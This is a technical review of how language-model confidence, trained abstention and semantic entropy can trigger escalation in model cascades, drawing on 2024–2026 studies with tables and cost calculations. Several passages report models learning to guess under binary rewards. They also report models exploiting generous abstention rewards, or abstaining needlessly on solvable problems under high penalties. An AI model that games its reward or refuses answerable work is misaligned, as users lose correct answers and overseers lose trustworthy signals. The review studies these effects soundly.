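A model can also overestimate what it can solve. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list open mathematics problems, all in geometric analysis, that it had at least an even chance of solving. The model gave each problem a probability and then attempted it. It solved nine of the 87 problems that were clearly stated and still open.

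The model's probabilities were far too high, but they helped to rank the problems. It solved 4 of the 17 problems it had given at least a 75% chance of solving, and 5 of the other 70. The AUROC of 0.71 is imprecise because there were only nine successes and some of the problems share a method of proof. The model stated its confidence before starting work, so the result applies more directly to a router than to a cascade.

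Together with the two studies above, this gives a picture of closely related OpenAI models on very different tasks:

| Task | Average stated confidence | Right or solved | Separation of right from wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about documents, clean condition (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 98.5% | 82.9% | Very little room for any, with every answer at 90% or above |
| Matching texts to writers' ages (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 64% | 63% | None (correlation −0.02) |
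| Open maths problems (GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra) | 61.7% | 10.3% | Some (AUROC 0.71) |

Stated confidence would work worst as a trigger in the best-calibrated row and would help somewhat in the worst-calibrated one. An operator who measured only one of the three rows would learn little about the other two.

A similar-looking task can give the opposite result. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked models to name the author of a single text, with no list of candidates. When Claude Fable 5.2 stated a confidence of 25% or more, it was right 87% of the time. Its stated confidence was much too low as a probability but worked very well as a cut-off. The result probably differs from Lee's because naming an author depends on having seen that person's writing, and a model may be able to tell whether a text is familiar. Guessing someone's age from their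 style depends on a rule of thumb, and the model can't tell from the text when the rule fails.

### Newer models on an unfamiliar task

In *EarthRecord*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested models released later in 2026. They gave twelve models decades of raw satellite data and asked 226 answerable questions about changes on the ground, such as whether a lake had shrunk. Each model used programming tools, attempted every question in three separate runs, and stated its confidence in each answer. The figures below exclude runs in which the model declined to answer.

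| Model | AUROC | Average confidence when right | Average confidence when wrong | Answers below 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.79 | 72% | 57% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.84 | 71% | 52% | 44% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.70 | 59% | 47% | 66% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.79 | 89% | 80% | 4% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.85 | 84% | 67% | 12% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.67 | 74% | 60% | 36% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.67 | 94% | 90% | 0.1% |

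The Claude models are now underconfident. Opus 5.5 was right on 79% of the answers it rated below 70% confidence. Gemini 3 Flash is still overconfident, and rated 89% of its answers at 90% confidence or higher. A 70% threshold would escalate more than a third of Opus's answers and almost none of Gemini's, so an operator who changes the first model in a cascade has to set the threshold again.

Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3 Flash had three of the lowest AUROCs among the twelve models. This is a problem for cascades, which need the cheap, fast model that goes first to be good at assessing its own answers. Haiku 5.5's AUROC of 0.70 was also lower than the 0.857 that Haiku 4.5 achieved on student conversations. The tasks are too different to conclude that the newer model is worse at judging itself. But Burleigh's result for Haiku can't be assumed to carry over to other work, so it is sensible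 to measure AUROC on a few hundred marked examples of the task in question.

In one part of the study, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the models' confidence would drop when the data was faulty. They altered the readings from one satellite, by up to 20% in most cases, although the ground had not changed. The models could have detected this by comparing that satellite with others covering the same period. But in just over half of the cases that a model had previously got right in all three runs, its answer became wrong. Average confidence in those answers fell only from 86% to 79%, and in nearly half of the runs confidence did not fall at all.

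A threshold low enough to keep most of the right answers would have kept many of these wrong ones too. The models had usually analysed the altered numbers correctly, so little in their analysis pointed to an error. In one of the few successful runs, DeepSeek Flash compared the faulty satellite's readings with those from four other sensors and discarded the satellite's readings from the year they diverged.

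## Training a model to admit doubt with Reinforced Hesitation

The triggers described so far use a model's confidence without changing how the model is trained. A developer can instead train the model to say "I don't know" when it would probably be wrong, and the system can then escalate those questions. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) calls its version of this training Reinforced Hesitation.

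### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) from OpenAI and Georgia Tech argue that the usual way of scoring models teaches them to guess. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. If a model has no information about someone's birthday, a guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so it earns 0.003 points on average. Guessing never scores worse than saying "I don't know", however unsure the model is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

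OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the paper, compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. The older model ranks higher on a leaderboard that counts only right answers. The newer one would be far more useful in a cascade, because it gives about a third as many wrong answers and marks about half the questions for escalation.

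Reasoning models usually learn from the same kind of score. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The questions came from HotpotQA, where each answer depends on facts from several paragraphs. After training, the model's stated confidence was nearly always above 90%, and its AUROC was 0.50, no better than guessing. The AUROC had been only 0.54 before training, so in this case the reward mainly failed to create a useful signal rather than destroying one.

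Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmark questions include a stated penalty for wrong answers. Mohamadi and colleagues found that stating a penalty has little effect on models that were not trained with one. They told 11 models from 2025 or earlier that a wrong answer would lose up to 100 points and that "I don't know" would lose none. The models almost never abstained on school maths, and none abstained on any of 1,273 medical exam questions. Graduate-level science questions were a partial exception, with GPT-4o's abstentions rising from 5% to 21%. In one case, DeepSeek-V3 wrote that "I don't know" was the safest reply and then gave a wrong answer anyway.

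### The break-even confidence

Reinforced Hesitation puts the penalty into the training reward. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses λ points. If an answer has a probability p of being right, giving it earns on average

p − λ × (1 − p)

Abstaining earns 0, so answering is better only when this is positive, which means

p > λ / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, the break-even confidence is 50%. With λ = 10, it is 10/11, or about 91%. A model with an 80% chance of being right should answer when λ = 1, because answering scores an average of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points. It should abstain when λ = 10, because answering would score an average of 0.8 − 2 = −1.2. Setting λ to 0 brings back ordinary training, in which a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining.

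The right λ for a cascade depends on both the price of escalation and the harm done by an error. The earlier example, in which escalation was worthwhile when the chance of being right was below 65%, corresponds to a λ of about 1.9.

### What happened as the penalty rose

Mohamadi and colleagues first used logic puzzles in which each person either always lies or always tells the truth, and the solver has to work out which. They trained separate copies of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, on 80,000 puzzles with different values of the penalty λ. With λ = 0, the model got about 84% right and hardly ever abstained. With λ = 1, it got 77.5% right and abstained on 19.5%, which leaves 3% wrong or unreadable. With λ = 10, it abstained on about a third of the puzzles, and more than 99% of the answers it gave were right.

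They then trained the larger Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems.

| Penalty λ | Break-even confidence | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 95.8% |

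Most of the benefit came from the smallest penalty. Raising λ from 0 to 1 removed almost half the errors and lowered the share of right answers by less than one percentage point. Raising it from 1 to 10 lowered the error rate by another 3.5 points but lowered the share of right answers by about 25 points.

The λ = 1 model tended to abstain on harder problems. It mostly abstained on 154 of the 2,538 test problems, and the λ = 0 model got only 34% of those right, compared with 88.5% overall.

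### Passing the question on or asking again

Mohamadi and colleagues tried two ways of using an abstention as a trigger. In the first, a question starts with the λ = 10 model, and each time a model abstains, the question goes to one with a lower penalty, down to λ = 0. On the puzzles, this gave 88.1% right answers with an average of 2.2 calls. On MATH, it gave 90.0% with 1.58 calls, only 1.5 points more than a single call to the λ = 0 model.

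All the models in this cascade are the same size, so the last one (λ = 0) is more willing to guess than the others but no more capable. On MATH, the cascade without that model left 4.6% of questions unanswered. Adding it raised right answers by 1.4 percentage points and wrong answers by 3.1, so it got fewer than a third of those questions right. An operator would probably do better to send such questions to a larger model or a person, which these experiments did not try.

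The second method is to ask the same model again, with some randomness, until it answers or reaches a limit. On the puzzles, increasing the limit from 1 attempt to 64 raised the λ = 1 model's accuracy from 77.5% to 92.5% and cut abstentions from 19.5% to 0.5%, but the share of wrong or unreadable answers rose from 3% to 7%. By comparison, a majority vote among the λ = 0 model's answers raised its accuracy only from 85% to 88%.

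Asking again probably works so well here because many abstentions come from attempts that got stuck. Mohamadi and colleagues read 44 abstentions on the puzzles, and in 59% of them the model cited time or effort, with phrases such as "This is taking too long". Another attempt may find a shorter route, but it seems less likely to help when the model is missing a fact.

On MATH, the λ = 1 model reached 90.3% with up to 16 attempts per problem and an average of 1.43 calls. A majority vote with the λ = 0 model reached 90.2% with four samples and 91.05% with 16. The λ = 1 model therefore used about two thirds fewer calls than the four-sample vote for nearly the same accuracy. This is a fairer estimate of the saving than the elevenfold difference from the 16-sample vote, because the 12 extra samples added less than one percentage point. The saving in money may be smaller, because the problems that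 need several attempts probably have the longest working.

### Special tokens for confidence

An abstention is a yes-or-no signal, so the operator can't adjust it after training. *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens* (Chuang, Sarma and colleagues, ICML 2025) presents Self-REF, a method that produces an adjustable score instead. The small model first answers a set of training questions. The researchers add a "confident" token after each right answer and an "unconfident" token after each wrong one, then train the model on the results. They exclude the wrong answers themselves from what the model learns to write, so it learns to doubt them without learning to repeat them. After training, the probabilities of the two tokens give a score in the same way as the yes/no check described earlier.

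Chuang and colleagues paired Llama 3 8B with Llama 3 70B and measured how many questions the pair had to send to the larger model to match its accuracy.

| Trigger | MMLU (broad exam questions) | OpenbookQA (school science) | GSM8K (school maths) | MedQA (medical exams) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-REF | 39% | 49% | 65% | 40% |
| Token probability after ordinary fine-tuning | 90% | 70% | 70% | 80% |
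| Stated confidence | 100% | 75% | 92% | 100% |

The second row is the fairest comparison, because fine-tuning also teaches the small model the subject, and the 70-billion-parameter model had no such training. Self-REF still needed far fewer escalations on three of the tests, but the difference on school maths was only five points. With Mistral 7B as the small model, Self-REF had to escalate at least 70% of questions on three of the four tests.

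With Mistral on MMLU, Self-REF needed the lowest escalation rate of the five signals tested, 70% against 95% or more for the others, even though its calibration was the worst, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.369.

### Rewarding honest probabilities

Damani and colleagues also tried to train calibration directly. Their method, RLCR, has the model write an answer and a stated confidence q, and the reward is

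reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score. A right answer with 80% confidence earns 1 − 0.04 = 0.96, and a wrong one with the same confidence loses 0.64.

The obvious worry is that a model could avoid the penalty by giving a nonsense answer with 0% confidence. That earns exactly 0. A model that states its true chance of being right, p, earns on average

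p − p(1 − p) = p²

which is always higher than 0 if the answer has any chance of being right, and grows as that chance rises. The best strategy is therefore to give the answer most likely to be right and state its probability honestly. When Damani and colleagues removed the first term and rewarded only the confidence, the model did collapse into empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence.

The next table compares RLCR with ordinary training on HotpotQA. The last two columns are averages over six other datasets that neither version had trained on.

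| Training and score | Accuracy, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, other datasets | ECE, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary reward, token probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| RLCR, stated confidence | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR greatly improved stated confidence with almost no loss of accuracy. On HotpotQA, however, the ordinary model's token probabilities were poorly calibrated but slightly better for ranking its answers. An operator who can read those probabilities and handles only one kind of question may not need the new training. RLCR had an advantage as a trigger on the unfamiliar datasets. But the RLCR model used 249 tokens per HotpotQA answer instead of 92, mostly to discuss its own uncertainty. Leaving out that discussion cut the total to 113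 and raised the ECE to 0.09.

Mohamadi and colleagues compared Reinforced Hesitation with RLCR-style training on MATH. They had the RLCR-style model abstain whenever its stated confidence was below λ/(1 + λ). Reinforced Hesitation scored about the same at λ = 0 and better at every higher penalty. At λ = 10, it answered 62.9% of problems correctly and 2.8% incorrectly, compared with 42.7% and 2.6% for the RLCR-style model.

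The gap at λ = 10 partly reflects the choice of threshold. With a threshold of 83%, the RLCR model answered 80.9% of questions correctly and 5.8% incorrectly, and using that threshold at λ = 10 would have cut Reinforced Hesitation's lead from about 19 points to about 12. Reinforced Hesitation also needed a separately trained model for each penalty. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single model and stated the penalty in the prompt, its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separate models. For an operator whose prices or risks change often, one model with an adjustable threshold is probably more practical.

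### New subjects and answers that nobody can mark

Hesitation learned in training carries over to new questions, but not completely. A small model that learned to hesitate on MedMCQA, a set of short medical exam questions, also hesitated on MedQA, whose questions are long descriptions of patients. With λ = 2, 75.5% of its answers were right on MedMCQA and 72.8% on MedQA. Both are medical multiple-choice tests, so this is evidence of transfer to a new format more than to a new subject.

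RLCR had a harder test, on six other datasets that included maths, science and trivia. It still ranked answers well, but its confidence was poorly calibrated. On SimpleQA, where it got only 12% right, its ECE was 0.34. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026) also report that confidence trained with a related reward generalises to unseen tasks. Moving Self-REF to a new dataset caused a slight loss for Mistral but a larger one for Llama, although Chuang and colleagues describe the loss as slight. Llama had to escalate 70% of MMLU questions when it had trained on OpenbookQA, compared with 39% when it had trained on MMLU.

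All of these methods need a person or program to grade each training answer, which is hard for open-ended replies. Human raters could score them, but *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) traces reward models' bias toward confident answers to human raters, so their scores could teach the model to hide its doubt. Kalai and colleagues suggest treating a long answer as wrong if it contains any falsehood, but concede that the number of falsehoods also matters. Mohamadi and colleagues leave tasks without exact answers to future work, so there is little evidence yet that Reinforced Hesitation would suit a general chat assistant.

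Correct answers can be marked wrong even in maths. Depending on λ, between 10% and 21% of the MATH answers marked wrong differed from the key only in notation. If this also happens during training with λ = 10, a correct answer in an unexpected format loses 10 points, which would push the model to abstain too often.

### When the model becomes too cautious

A high enough penalty can make a model stop answering almost entirely. This happened at λ = 20 on the puzzles and at λ = 10 in medicine, where the model abstained on 99.6% of MedMCQA questions. The break-even confidence at λ = 10 is 91%, and none of the medical models had been right on more than 87% of the questions they chose to answer. An operator therefore can't set λ from the seriousness of an error alone, because a weak model may have almost no answers that reach the break-even confidence.

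Less extreme penalties also produce needless abstentions. The λ = 0 model solved one puzzle on every attempt, while the λ = 10 model abstained on it 72% of the time, sometimes after following the same reasoning almost to the end. On MATH, the λ = 10 model mostly abstained on 878 problems, and the λ = 0 model got 75% of those right. Damani and colleagues suggest that models that abstain on hard problems during training also get fewer chances to learn to solve them.

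Rewarding abstention too generously carries the same risk. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a scheme that gives full reward both for a right answer and for admitting uncertainty, so a model could get the maximum reward by always abstaining. In practice, Qwen3-8B still answered some questions, but it abstained on 55% of those in PopQA, a trivia test. Its accuracy on the rest rose from 22% to 40%.

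If the small model in a cascade costs $1 per thousand questions and the large one costs $25, escalating every abstention on MATH would cost about $2.50 per thousand questions with λ = 1 and $9.60 with λ = 10. A moderate penalty is therefore a sensible place to start. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a reward that Mohamadi and colleagues calculate is equivalent to λ between 0.03 and 1.86. Moderate settings of that reward cut wrong answers significantly without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

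## Cisco's test of whether doubt predicts that a larger model will help

When a model says "I don't know", the operator learns that its answer would probably be wrong, but not whether a larger model would do better. In a cascade, the operator pays for the larger model's call whether or not it helps, so a trigger should find the wrong answers that the larger model would get right. Most of the experiments so far measured how well a signal finds wrong answers in general. In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026), Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan of Cisco tested one signal on both abilities. They also describe how some of their own good results failed simple checks, which can be applied to any trigger.

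### Measuring disagreement in meaning

The signal is a simplified form of semantic entropy. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed that measure in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* to catch answers that a model has made up. A model that is making up an answer tends to give a different one each time it is asked, so the method looks for answers that differ in meaning and ignores differences in wording.

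In Cisco's version, the small model answers the same question ten times, with some randomness. A program reduces each response to its final answer. A separate language model with about 400 million parameters then compares the answers in pairs, and two answers go into the same group if each implies the other. The score is the entropy of the groups, divided by its largest possible value:

H = −Σ (p_c × log p_c) / log k

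Here p_c is the share of answers in group c, and k is the number of samples. If seven of the ten answers are 18, two are 20 and one is 24, the shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the score is 0.80 / 2.30 = 0.35. The score ranges from 0, when all ten answers match, to 1, when all ten differ. The system escalates a question if its score is above a threshold. Otherwise, it returns the most common answer.

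This is close to the agreement score in the first section, which uses only the share of the most common answer. Entropy also depends on how the other answers are spread. If seven of the ten answers match, the entropy score is 0.27 when the other three also match each other and 0.41 when all three differ.

Reducing each response to its final answer was essential. When the researchers compared whole responses to a question about the capital of Australia, several samples correctly named Canberra and then added invented details. Because those details differed, the score was close to 1 even though nearly all the samples agreed on the answer. Most replies from a chat assistant have no short final answer to extract, so this version of the method would be hard to use on them.

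### Wrong answers and fixable ones

The main experiment used 250 word problems from GSM8K, with Google's open models Gemma 3 1B as the small model and Gemma 3 12B as the large one. The small model got 37.2% right and the large one 48.4%. At least one was right on 57.2%. So only the large model was right on 20.0% (57.2 − 37.2), and only the small one on 8.8% (57.2 − 48.4).

| | Large model right | Large model wrong |
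|---|---|---|
| Small model right | 28.4% | 8.8% |
| Small model wrong | 20.0% | 42.8% |

Escalation helps only on the 20.0% of problems that the large model solved and the small model did not. The small model was wrong on 62.8% of the problems, so the large model could correct just under a third of the small model's errors.

Semantic entropy predicted the small model's errors well (AUROC 0.871) but was worse at predicting which questions escalation would help with (AUROC 0.734). This is because the small model is also uncertain about many problems that both models get wrong, where escalation doesn't help.

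A rough calculation shows that the signal carries little information about which errors are fixable. If a score separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.871 but ranked fixable and unfixable errors alike, its AUROC for benefit would be about 0.67. The measured value was somewhat better, at 0.734. But with new samples for the same 250 problems, it was 0.682, almost exactly what the calculation gives for that run. On 150 other problems it was 0.648, while the AUROC for errors was still 0.863.

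Pishehvar and colleagues call benefit an unfair target for a signal computed without the large model. That is reasonable if the aim is to compare ways of measuring a model's doubt. But an operator pays for the large model to get that benefit, and should measure it even if the signal predicts it poorly.

But the figure of one third may be far too low. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (Kamath, Ferret and colleagues, 2025) gives GSM8K scores of 62.8% and 94.4% for the same two models. The Cisco paper does not explain the gap, but its experiments capped each response at 256 tokens, which may have cut some solutions short. With Google's scores, the small model would be wrong on 37.2% of problems and the large one on 5.6%, so escalation could repair at least about 85% of the small model's errors. Finding the small model's errors would then be nearly the same task as finding the problems where the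 large model helps. The difference matters most when the large model also fails often.

The cap could also have made the signal look better than it is. If a solution stops halfway, the last number is probably an intermediate result, which is likely to vary between samples. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from unfinished solutions rather than doubt about the answer.

### What happened to the escalated questions

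The rates in the paper work out to the following counts for the 250 problems.

| Problems escalated | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Both models right | Both models wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 14 | 1 | 3 | 25 | 42.4% |
| 92 | 34 | 2 | 6 | 50 | 50.0% |
| 140 | 45 | 6 | 13 | 76 | 52.8% |
| 223 | 50 | 19 | 48 | 106 | 49.6% |
| 250 (all) | 50 | 22 | 71 | 107 | 48.4% |

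Accuracy peaked when the cascade escalated 140 of the 250 problems (56%). That was 9.3 percentage points better than escalating the same number at random and 4.4 points better than using the large model for everything. The cascade beat the large model because it escalated 45 of the 50 problems that only the large model got right, and kept the small model's answer on 16 of the 22 that only the small model got right. The best threshold comes from the same problems it was tested on, so a live cascade would probably do a little worse.

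Pishehvar and colleagues track two kinds of bad escalation. An escalation is harmful if the large model replaces a right answer with a wrong one, and wasted if the small model was already right, whether or not the large model is also right. At the best threshold, 4.3% of escalations were harmful and 13.5% were wasted.

Neither rate includes the 76 problems that both models got wrong, which made up more than half of the escalations. Each costs as much as a needless escalation and still leaves the user with a wrong answer. An operator should count these problems separately because they need a different remedy. The researchers suggest letting the router decline to answer when neither model is likely to be right. If people are available, the system could send them these questions instead.

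### Doubt or just difficulty

Semantic entropy had also looked good on the researchers' first benchmark, a set of invented sums of varying length. It detected the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.830 in one run and 0.867 in another. The researchers then scored each sum by multiplying its number of digits by its number of operations, which a few lines of code can compute from the question. This score had AUROCs of 0.839 and 0.830. The researchers withdrew the result because the ten samples had added nothing.

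They recommend this comparison for every trigger, because any signal that rises with difficulty will appear to detect errors. Anthropic's P(IK) had the same problem, since much of what predicts one model's success also predicts another's.

GSM8K has no difficulty labels, so the researchers counted the calculation steps in each reference solution. This count predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.649, compared with 0.871 for entropy. The researchers consider the result strong because the count comes from the solution, which a working router would not have. But the number of steps is only a rough guide to how hard a word problem is. A better comparison would be with a classifier trained to predict errors from the question or from the model's internal activity, like those described in the section on Anthropic's experiments. Entropy's lead over such a classifier might be much smaller.

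Difficulty is an even worse predictor of whether escalation will help. Both models get the easiest questions right and the hardest ones wrong, so escalation helps most on questions of medium difficulty. On GSM8K, the step count predicted benefit with an AUROC of 0.522, hardly better than guessing. A trigger that escalates the most doubtful answers first can have the same weakness. AutoMix's router avoided it by keeping the small model's answers on the lowest-scoring questions, which GPT-4 also tended to get wrong.

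The experiments with sums also show how unstable such measurements are. Two runs used the same 96 questions and the same models, but the AUROC for errors differed by 0.037 only because the random samples differed. The researchers therefore treat differences below about 0.04 as noise. In an earlier pilot with only 15 questions, a mix of entropy and token probability separated right from wrong answers perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but the same mix scored about 0.75 on the 96 questions.

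The relationship between token probability alone and errors reversed between the sums and GSM8K. On the sums, its AUROC for errors was 0.43, so the small model tended to give higher probabilities to its wrong answers, while on GSM8K the AUROC was 0.65. The researchers suspect that harder sums lead to longer working, with many predictable connecting words that raise the average token probability, but they have not tested this.

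### How much a perfect router could gain

Before testing any signal, an operator can check the most a router could gain over always using the large model. A perfect router would be right whenever either model is right, so its gain is the share of questions that only the small model gets right. This was 8.8 percentage points on GSM8K but only 2.1 on the sums, although the large model got 65.6% of the sums right and the small model 38.5%.

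Pishehvar and colleagues conclude that a benchmark with so little to gain is not worth a full test. That is true if the aim is to beat the large model's accuracy, but many operators build a cascade to save money. A perfect router would need the large model for only 29% of the questions and would still be slightly more accurate than using it for all of them. A real trigger could save a good deal of money on such a task even if it didn't raise accuracy.

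The researchers also tried PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about obscure subjects. In a small preliminary sample, the 1B model got 12% right and the 12B model 28%, and both were wrong on the other 72%. They stopped there because neither model had learned most of the facts. A search tool or a relevant document would help more with these questions than a larger model of the same kind. The scores were initially about half as high because the grading program looked only at the last sentence of each response, so it marked an answer wrong if the model gave the right name first and then added a detail.

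### The price of ten samples

The researchers' first cost figures treated the ten samples as a single unit, which hid the main expense. Suppose one answer from the small model costs 1 and one from the large model costs γ. If the system draws k samples for every question and escalates a share r, then

cost of the cascade = k + r × γ

Always using the large model costs γ, so the cascade is cheaper only if

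γ > k / (1 − r)

At the best threshold on GSM8K, k is 10 and r is 0.56, so the cascade breaks even only if the large model costs about 23 times as much as the small one. The researchers estimate the cost ratio from parameter counts, and Gemma 3 12B has 12 times as many parameters as Gemma 3 1B. At that ratio, the cascade costs 10 + 0.56 × 12 = 16.7 units per question, 39% more than the 12 units for the large model alone.

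Escalating less often does not solve the problem. With ten samples and a cost ratio of 12, the cascade is cheaper than using the large model alone only if it escalates fewer than one question in six. At about that rate, its accuracy was 42.4%, six points below the large model's.

Cisco reran the test with three, five and ten samples, and fewer samples worked better. The last column shows the escalation rate at which the cascade costs as much as the large model alone.

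| Samples | AUROC for errors | AUROC for benefit | Small model's accuracy | Break-even escalation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.791 | 0.630 | 31.2% | 75% |
| 5 | 0.865 | 0.693 | 36.4% | 58% |
| 10 | 0.862 | 0.682 | 39.2% | 17% |

Five samples were as good as ten for detecting errors. With five samples and a 55% escalation rate, the cascade got 52.0% of problems right for 11.6 units, while the large model alone got 48.4% right for 12 units. When the researchers combined entropy with token probability, five samples and a 40% escalation rate gave 50.8% for 9.8 units. That is 18% fewer units than the large model used, but the gain in accuracy is only six problems out of 250. The extra samples also improve the small model's answers, because the system returns the most common one.

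Sampling is much easier to afford when the price gap is wider. If the large model costs 25 times as much as the small one, ten samples save money as long as fewer than 60% of questions are escalated. If it costs 60 times as much, as in the cheapest of AutoMix's pairings, the limit is 83%. These figures leave out the cost of the model that compares the answers, which has to check 45 pairs for each question. For maths, comparing the numbers directly would probably work just as well.

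Soiffer, Kolawole and Smith (2025), in *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades*, tested agreement among three different small models instead of repeated samples from one. Each model answers once, and if their answers are not similar enough, the question goes to Llama 3.1 70B. Using 40% of the computation needed to run the 70B model on every question, the cascade scored 84.3% on SQuAD, a reading test, against 82.7% for the 70B model. It matched the large model at translation and came close at summarising. On TriviaQA, where the models had to answer from memory, it scored well below the large model, at 75.0% against 80.7%. A single small model with token probability as the trigger scored higher than the cascade on that test, at 77.6%.

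Pishehvar and colleagues also built a router that needs no sampling when a question arrives. They stored 150 GSM8K problems with both models' results. For a new problem, the router finds the most similar stored ones and uses the models' results on those to decide whether to escalate. At a 56% escalation rate this costs 6.8 units, which the paper compares with 12 for the large model. However, the router detected errors with an AUROC of only 0.607. Random escalation at the same rate costs 6.7 units and gets 43.5% right, so the router was probably less accurate than the large model.

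This router predicted the large model's success far better on the sums, with an AUROC of 0.908, than on GSM8K, where its AUROC was 0.518. The researchers had expected a drop because the router could judge a sum's difficulty from its resemblance to other sums, since similar sums are nearly always equally hard, while similar word problems can differ greatly in difficulty.

### Why finding errors is not enough

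Bouchard derived a formula that shows how much accuracy a trigger adds. Each escalation replaces the first model's answer with the later model's. A useful score is low where the first model is wrong, but it loses value if it is also low where the later model is wrong. For a cascade of two models, the gain over escalating the same number of questions at random, averaged over all escalation rates, is

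average gain = p₁(1 − p₁)(A₁ − 0.5) − p₂(1 − p₂)(A₂ − 0.5)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the accuracies of the first and second models. A₁ is the AUROC of the first model's score for predicting its own success, and A₂ is the AUROC of the same score for predicting the second model's success.

The Cisco results on GSM8K include all four numbers. The small model's accuracy was 0.372 and entropy predicted its success with an AUROC of 0.871, so the first term is 8.7 percentage points. The large model's accuracy was 0.484 and entropy predicted its success with an AUROC of 0.639, so the second term is 3.5 points. The average gain is therefore 5.2 points, which agrees with the gains Cisco measured at different escalation rates.

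The number of steps in the reference solution, by contrast, predicts both models' errors about equally well. Its AUROCs were 0.649 for the small model and 0.633 for the large one, so the two terms almost cancel and the average gain is only 0.2 points. Difficulty helps somewhat in finding the small model's errors, but it is nearly useless for deciding which of them to escalate.

Bouchard tested the same effect with simulated confidence scores that predicted the first model's success with an AUROC of 0.9. He then made the scores depend more on how often seven other models failed on each question, while keeping that AUROC the same. On SimpleQA, two-model cascades went from beating a random choice of questions by an average of 3.5 points to doing 1.6 points worse, even though the scores were still just as good at finding the first model's errors.

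His real scores came from eight models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, on five benchmarks. Their AUROCs for predicting whether a larger model would help were between 0.45 and 0.79. The best results were on TriviaQA, while on SimpleQA no score did much better than guessing.

An operator with graded answers from both models can train a score to predict the benefit of using the larger model directly. Bouchard compared scores trained on benefit with scores trained on the first model's correctness, using the same inputs. When the input was a numerical summary of the question and answer, training on benefit improved the cascades by 1.3 to 2.7 points on four of the five benchmarks and made no difference on MMLU. When the input was token probabilities, the improvement was at most 0.6 points.

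The Cisco researchers got a larger improvement by training a small classifier on the model's internal activity to predict whether a larger model would help. Together with other changes, this raised the AUROC on sums from 0.733 to 0.895. But the test had only 26 questions, and the number the cascade answered correctly rose from 15 to 16.

### Why a third model adds so little

Bouchard also tested how many models a cascade needs. For each of 500 budgets, he searched for the best models and thresholds on half the questions, then tested them on the other half. He repeated this with 50 different splits. Cascades of two models beat the best single model within the budget by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points on average.

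Much of that gain probably comes from spending more of the budget rather than from the trigger. If the budget falls between the prices of two models, an operator limited to one must use the cheaper model and leave money unspent. A cascade can spend that money on sending some questions to the more expensive model, which would raise accuracy even if the questions were chosen at random. On SimpleQA, cascades using confidence-based scores gained an average of 6.2 to 8.2 points over the best single model but only 0.03 to 1.2 points over random escalation. The two averages are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large.

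Allowing more than two models did not improve average accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons, and the largest improvement was 0.43 points. The search often chose three models because they did better on the first half of the questions, but the advantage usually disappeared on the second half. With one trained score on SimpleQA, allowing up to five models made the cascade 4.5 points worse than allowing two. More stages mean more thresholds to set, which makes overfitting more likely.

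A third model still added little when Bouchard chose and tested cascades on the same questions, so overfitting cannot be the whole explanation. Questions reach the third model only after the first two have both shown doubt, and many of these questions are hard for every model. In simulations where each model's score had an AUROC of 0.9 and reflected only that model's correctness, a third model added 0.4 to 1.1 points on four benchmarks. Those gains disappeared when the scores also reflected difficulty shared between models.

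FrugalGPT's cascades had three models, and Chen and colleagues did not compare them with the best two-model cascade. An operator building a cascade should probably start with two models and focus on choosing them well. Three may still be better at a particular budget, since most of these results are averages over many budgets.

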